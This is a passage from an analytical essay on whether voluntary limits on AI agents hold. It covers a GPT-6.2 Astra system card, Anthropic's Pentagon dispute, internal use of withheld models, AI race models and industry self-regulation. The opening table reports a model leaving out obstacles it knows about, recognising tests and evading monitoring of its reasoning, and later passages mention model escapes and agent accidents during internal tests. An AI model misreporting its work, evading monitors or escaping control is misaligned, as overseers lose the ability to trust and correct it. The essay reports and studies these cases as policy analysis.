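The safety evidence was less impressive. OpenAI published it in a *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the findings:

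| Question | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Does it behave as intended in most alignment tests? | About the same |
| Does it report obstacles it knows about? | More likely to leave them out |
| Does it show signs of recognizing tests? | More often |
| Can it evade monitoring of its reasoning? | Better at it in some tests |

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the model already on sale, in effect applying something like EASA's test of equivalent safety. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that model on most measures but was somewhat worse on honest reporting, one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly fallen short.

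That does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have scored far worse on the same test, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than trying to deceive researchers. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell how much improved in those seven weeks. Mowshowitz, who thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, also objects that people give more demanding work to models as they become more capable, so a score that stays level means that safety is declining.

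### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contract's terms prohibited using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused in February 2026.

Only the weapons limit is a refusal on safety grounds in the sense used here. Amodei objected to the models' unreliability, so a sufficiently reliable model could in principle end the refusal. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability but did not say how reliable a model would have to be. Its objection to surveillance concerned civil liberties, which a more accurate model would threaten further.

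The Pentagon had serious arguments. Unlike a software supplier, an elected government answers to voters, Congress and the courts for how its forces fight. If every supplier could attach its own moral conditions, commanders would have to keep track of dozens of private rules, some of them vague. A dispute over whether a use was allowed could also arise during an attack, when there is no time to settle it. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they did not want to use AI weapons without human involvement, an issue the Pentagon's directive on autonomy also addresses.

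Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up with AI. For instance, agencies can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans, and AI makes it far easier to combine those data into profiles of individuals. The Pentagon's assurances also weaken its case a little, because if it had no plans for either use, accepting the limits would have changed little in the short term. The main disagreement was over who should set such limits, and a government has good reason not to leave that decision to a contractor.

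On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, much as a dissatisfied customer can cancel a contract. The Pentagon also designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, which is harder to defend. That label is intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems, and it also affects other defense contractors that use Claude. The government argued that a company willing to restrict its model might alter or disable it during a conflict. Anthropic denied that it could do so.

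The designation greatly increased the cost of the refusal. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In August a court ruled against the designation, but the litigation has continued. Semafor reported that on September 3 the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos.

Anthropic kept its limits despite losing the contract and receiving the designation. As with the Metro's slower trains, the sacrifice is strong evidence that the company meant what it said. The limits may also have helped the company because they appealed to many of its employees and customers, but it could hardly have counted on that benefit outweighing the harm from a conflict with the government.

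The February break had little effect on the Pentagon's access to AI. Within a day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon, saying its own contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. By September the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Fortune.

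### Amazon's disputed rule

Companies that use AI tools can also restrict them. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for software changes made with AI assistance.

Amazon denied introducing the rule. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had not caused any of them. The newspaper had seen internal material, but Amazon is in a better position to know its own rules. Amazon also sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to deny that they cause outages. Without the text of the instruction, the case remains a reported refusal, with no known duration or published condition for ending it.

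If such a rule exists anywhere, its main drawback is the time it takes from senior engineers. Suppose AI tools raise an engineer's output from ten changes a week to 30. A senior colleague who spends 20 minutes on each change would need ten hours a week to review them, up from about three. The reviewer may delay the work or read less carefully, and automation bias makes less careful reading more likely if most of the changes are good.

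### Models withheld from the public but used inside

Like Amazon, the companies that build the leading AI models both sell AI and use it. When one of them withholds a model from customers, its own staff may go on using it. Anthropic's employees had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for about six weeks, since late February, when the company announced that it would not release the model to the public.

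Internal use is a reasonable way to learn about a model, and a company can watch its own systems more closely than a customer's. A company that withholds a model from sale can also still use it to write code and help with research on the next one, so limiting release may cost the company less than the lost sales suggest.

But much of the accident risk remains. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an internal test, and the September escape also involved a research model that no customer had used. People inside an AI company also tend to give agents access to valuable assets such as its code and computing clusters. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

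OpenAI and Anthropic have also started to limit internal use of their models. According to OpenAI's safety overview, by the time the company released GPT-6 Astra, it required such models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, and it monitored the models' reasoning and actions during that use. Amodei's November announcement included an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This limit is narrow, but it delays a benefit to Anthropic's own research that a ban on sales would not affect.

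AI companies may face more pressure to keep their models for internal use only. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

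## Judging whether a limit on AI agents will last

Anthropic's refusal to release Claude Mythos Preview lasted nine weeks before the company put a similar model on general sale. Its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons has survived the loss of a contract and a long court fight. Anthropic could have dropped either limit whenever it liked, so the fact that both were voluntary does not explain the difference. Seven questions, drawn from the older cases, are more useful:

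1. Was safety the reason? The best evidence is a real sacrifice or documents from before the decision.
2. What evidence would change the decision? A test with a pass mark is best. Without one, a limit can end too early or outlast its reason, as the Washington Metro's did.
3. Does the limit cover the part that is dangerous? The way to check is to trace how the feared accident would happen and see whether it still could.
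4. What does the limit cost, and does the cost grow over time?
5. What do rivals do, and do they gain when this organization holds back?
6. Who can enforce the limit, other than the organization itself?
7. Who decides when it ends, and does that person or body profit from ending it?

Questions 4 and 5 measure the pressure to abandon a limit, and questions 6 and 7 identify the obstacles to abandoning it. The table applies all seven questions to Anthropic's two limits.

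| Question | Withholding Mythos Preview from general release | Barring Claude from fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Was safety the reason? | Probably, though publicity and running costs may have played a part | Yes, to judge by the price Anthropic paid |
| What evidence would change it? | Safeguards that block the worst outputs, with no pass mark | More reliable models, with no figure |
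| Does it cover the danger? | Attacks by most customers, but not accidents inside Anthropic | Only weapons that would use Claude |
| What does it cost? | Sales, for as long as it lasts | A contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps billions in other revenue |
| What do rivals do? | Build similar models within months | Supply the Pentagon already |
| Who can enforce it? | Only Anthropic | Only Anthropic |
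| Who decides when it ends? | Anthropic | Anthropic, under pressure from the government |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so the cases differ mainly in the pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to sell a model like Mythos, and its lead was worth less each month as rivals caught up. In the weapons case, a rival took the Pentagon's business within a day, and Anthropic has already absorbed much of the cost. Giving in now would win back some revenue but anger employees and customers who supported the refusal. The weapons limit therefore looks more likely to last, though Anthropic's leaders could still trade it away in a settlement. Two cases with known histories do not prove that the procedure works, because anyone filling in the table already knows what happened.

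### The race model

The fifth question has its own body of theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

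A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for *enmity*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and that all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to cut further once the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

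If µ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The risk rises with more teams and more enmity between them. It also rises when teams know each other's progress, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will take only as much care as it can without losing the lead.

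Bova and colleagues use the model to test a *windfall clause*, in which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. This makes losing less bad for a firm, which has an effect like reducing enmity. Suppose the winner must donate half its profit to causes that the firms regard as only 20% as bad as a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break the promise.

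These percentages are not forecasts. The race in the model has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release one system after another. The model also leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who avoid unsafe products. Its result about knowledge is the least secure, because the teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another.

Models in which firms do react lead to the opposite conclusion about openness. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria (situations in which neither firm gains by changing only its own plan) where neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

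*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same two economists, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

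*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the winner gains so much that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The disagreement is partly about whether a company benefits from holding back. It benefits a great deal if its rival would see it stop and do the same, but gains no protection if it expects the rival to cause the disaster anyway.

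### When companies can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that competition can reduce safety but argue that this is not inevitable. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not cut safety testing until their products are barely worth having. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they had an interest in showing that companies like it could be trusted to cooperate, but their argument does not depend on trust alone.

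In a simple model, a company and its rival each choose between caution and haste. Suppose the company values the outcome at 10 if both are cautious, 2 if only it is cautious, 8 if only the rival is cautious, and 4 if neither is. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution has the higher expected value when 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is true whenever *p* is above one half.

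Changing the invented numbers shows how the five conditions in Askell and colleagues work. More trust means a higher *p*. A company needs less trust if the shared benefit from caution is bigger, the shared loss from haste is bigger, or a company that is cautious alone is better protected. For example, if being cautious alone is worth 3 instead of 2, *p* need only exceed one third. The fifth condition is that exploiting a cautious rival should bring little advantage. If it is worth 11 instead of 8, no amount of trust is enough. Wall Street firms faced something like this with index arbitrage in 1988.

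Leading AI companies are closely matched, which Askell and colleagues expect to make cooperation harder. But the companies face the same choice about whether to hold back with every new model, and a company that will need its rivals' restraint next year has a reason to show some now.

### Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a self-regulation program with more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

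King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They weighted by toxicity the emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility with others of similar size and type. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

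Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the program, and members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the program failed to help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same period. A company could join and benefit from the program's reputation while leaving the cleanup to others.

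Later research suggests that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants using one method and 0.66 using another. The size of the estimate depends heavily on correcting for which firms chose to join, but both methods find a reduction. A plausible reason for the different effects on accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms other people.

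If that is right, self-regulation should work better for AI accidents that hurt the developer, such as an agent damaging the developer's systems, than for accidents that hurt strangers. Outside checks may not prevent the latter. Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

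American nuclear operators went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant. The results stay private, but Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives must meet to discuss the evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants have to answer for them in front of their peers. According to a presentation published by CSIS, INPO's ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

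*Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that INPO had no legal power over the operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did have that power, and GAO found no evidence that it used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Executives therefore knew that ignoring their peers could lead the commission to intervene.

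In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees judges the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. Its effect is hard to isolate because every US operator belonged, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time. The operators also had unusually little reason to cut corners, because regulation limited economic competition between them. They all feared that another meltdown could end the whole industry. AI companies may share such a fear, but they compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn valuable secrets.

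### Does useful technology always arrive?

People who doubt that AI limits can last often argue from history. They say that somebody will build any useful technology, and that a country or company that holds back only gives an advantage to someone less careful. By this argument, the Metro was bound to return to automatic driving, and Google was bound to release a chatbot.

Matthijs Maas reads the history the opposite way in an essay for Verfassungsblog. Governments started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

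*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers three cases in some depth: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Deliberate-infection trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The group's longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes airships and human genetic engineering, but marks those as not yet investigated.

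The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The claim that a technology will arrive eventually has no deadline, so a list of unbuilt machines can't refute it. Maas's own examples include technologies that came very late, such as a weaving device that appeared in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving, and firearms in Japan after a 250-year ban. Someone deciding on a limit needs to know how long it will hold and whether that is long enough for its purpose. A ten-year delay is enough if the technology takes eight years to make safe, but not if the goal is to prevent it permanently.

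Neither reading applies to AI agents without adjustment. AI Impacts admits that the main weakness of its three cases is that nobody in particular stood to collect the benefits. A cooler planet helps everyone, so no company gave up large profits by leaving geoengineering alone, whereas an AI company is paid for every task its agents do. Scientists also made geoengineering research taboo early, while thousands of people have already built careers on AI. Anyone can see a nuclear plant being built, but a data center training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine.

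Some features of these cases also apply to AI. In all three, the people who could say no expected to be blamed for a disaster but to get little credit for a benefit. Opponents of nuclear power and of risky medical trials still cite accidents and abuses from decades ago, so the escapes of OpenAI's models in 2026 could strengthen support for limits for a long time. But AI Impacts warns that even a success on the scale of nuclear regulation might not be enough, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world.

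### How AI agents differ from trains and missiles

The Metro knew how many trains it had and could ban automatic driving on all of them. An AI model is a file, and someone who steals or leaks it can run as many copies as they have computers for. The company cannot recall those copies. As long as the file stays on the company's own servers, however, the company can restrict every copy at once with a single change, whereas the Army needed years to retrain Patriot crews.

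Trains and missiles each do one job. Commanders could forbid Patriot to fire automatically and still use its radar. But an AI agent that can find a flaw in a program can help repair the program or attack it, so a company has to tell these uses apart by judging the user or the request. The filters that do this make mistakes, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

The use of AI agents inside a company is hard to see. Even the Metro's own controllers overlooked an operator who broke the ban on automatic driving, and outsiders can see far less of the agents working inside an AI company. This matters to rivals as well as to the public. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. Because each firm knows its rivals face the same temptation,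 it has less reason to keep the agreement itself.

Finally, some rivals, such as Moonshot in China, publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone can then run the model and remove its safety training, and no regulator can withdraw it. One company's limit therefore protects the public from a given ability only until an open model has it too, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

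### Efforts to bind the limits in late 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for help with these problems. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on July 28 (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had 1,171. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

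The letter's signatories argue that no company can safely act alone, so they ask for the means to slow down but do not yet ask anyone to do so. The letter raises trust, in Askell and colleagues' terms, because each company now knows that senior people at its rivals have the same worry. But signing required no sacrifice from the companies, and nobody can hold them to it.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower growth in what AI models can do. Other major developers backed the call, while policymakers remained divided (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). China called the idea a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*).

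The usual objection to any American limit is competition from China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Both arguments have force, but the first weakens as Chinese companies rely less on American models.

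On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

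Kaplan's objection is especially serious for agents, which gain much of their skill from reinforcement learning. Perplexity does not capture the effects of that training well, and Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more of it. Both companies paused reinforcement learning after the July accidents. A poorly chosen measure also weakened Wall Street's collar. Even so, two rivals are now comparing numbers, and a shared measure would let each check the other. Neither company has yet agreed to stop at a particular figure.

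State laws are already binding, but they mostly require disclosure. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These rules make it harder for a company to abandon a limit quietly, but the company still chooses the limit.

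Congress is considering stronger measures, but none had become law by December 4. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
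| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Accidents can happen before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The agents that caused the accidents of July 2026 were running in internal tests, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Evaluators inside the company might have stopped them. The principles for legislation that Amodei supports include embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An industry that asks to be inspected deserves some credit, although established companies can afford inspection more easily than new competitors can.

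Until a law passes, each company can bind only itself, and one company acting alone slows AI very little. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A joint limit would have to cover the smaller experiments that continue during such a delay, which are also the hardest for a rival or a regulator to see.
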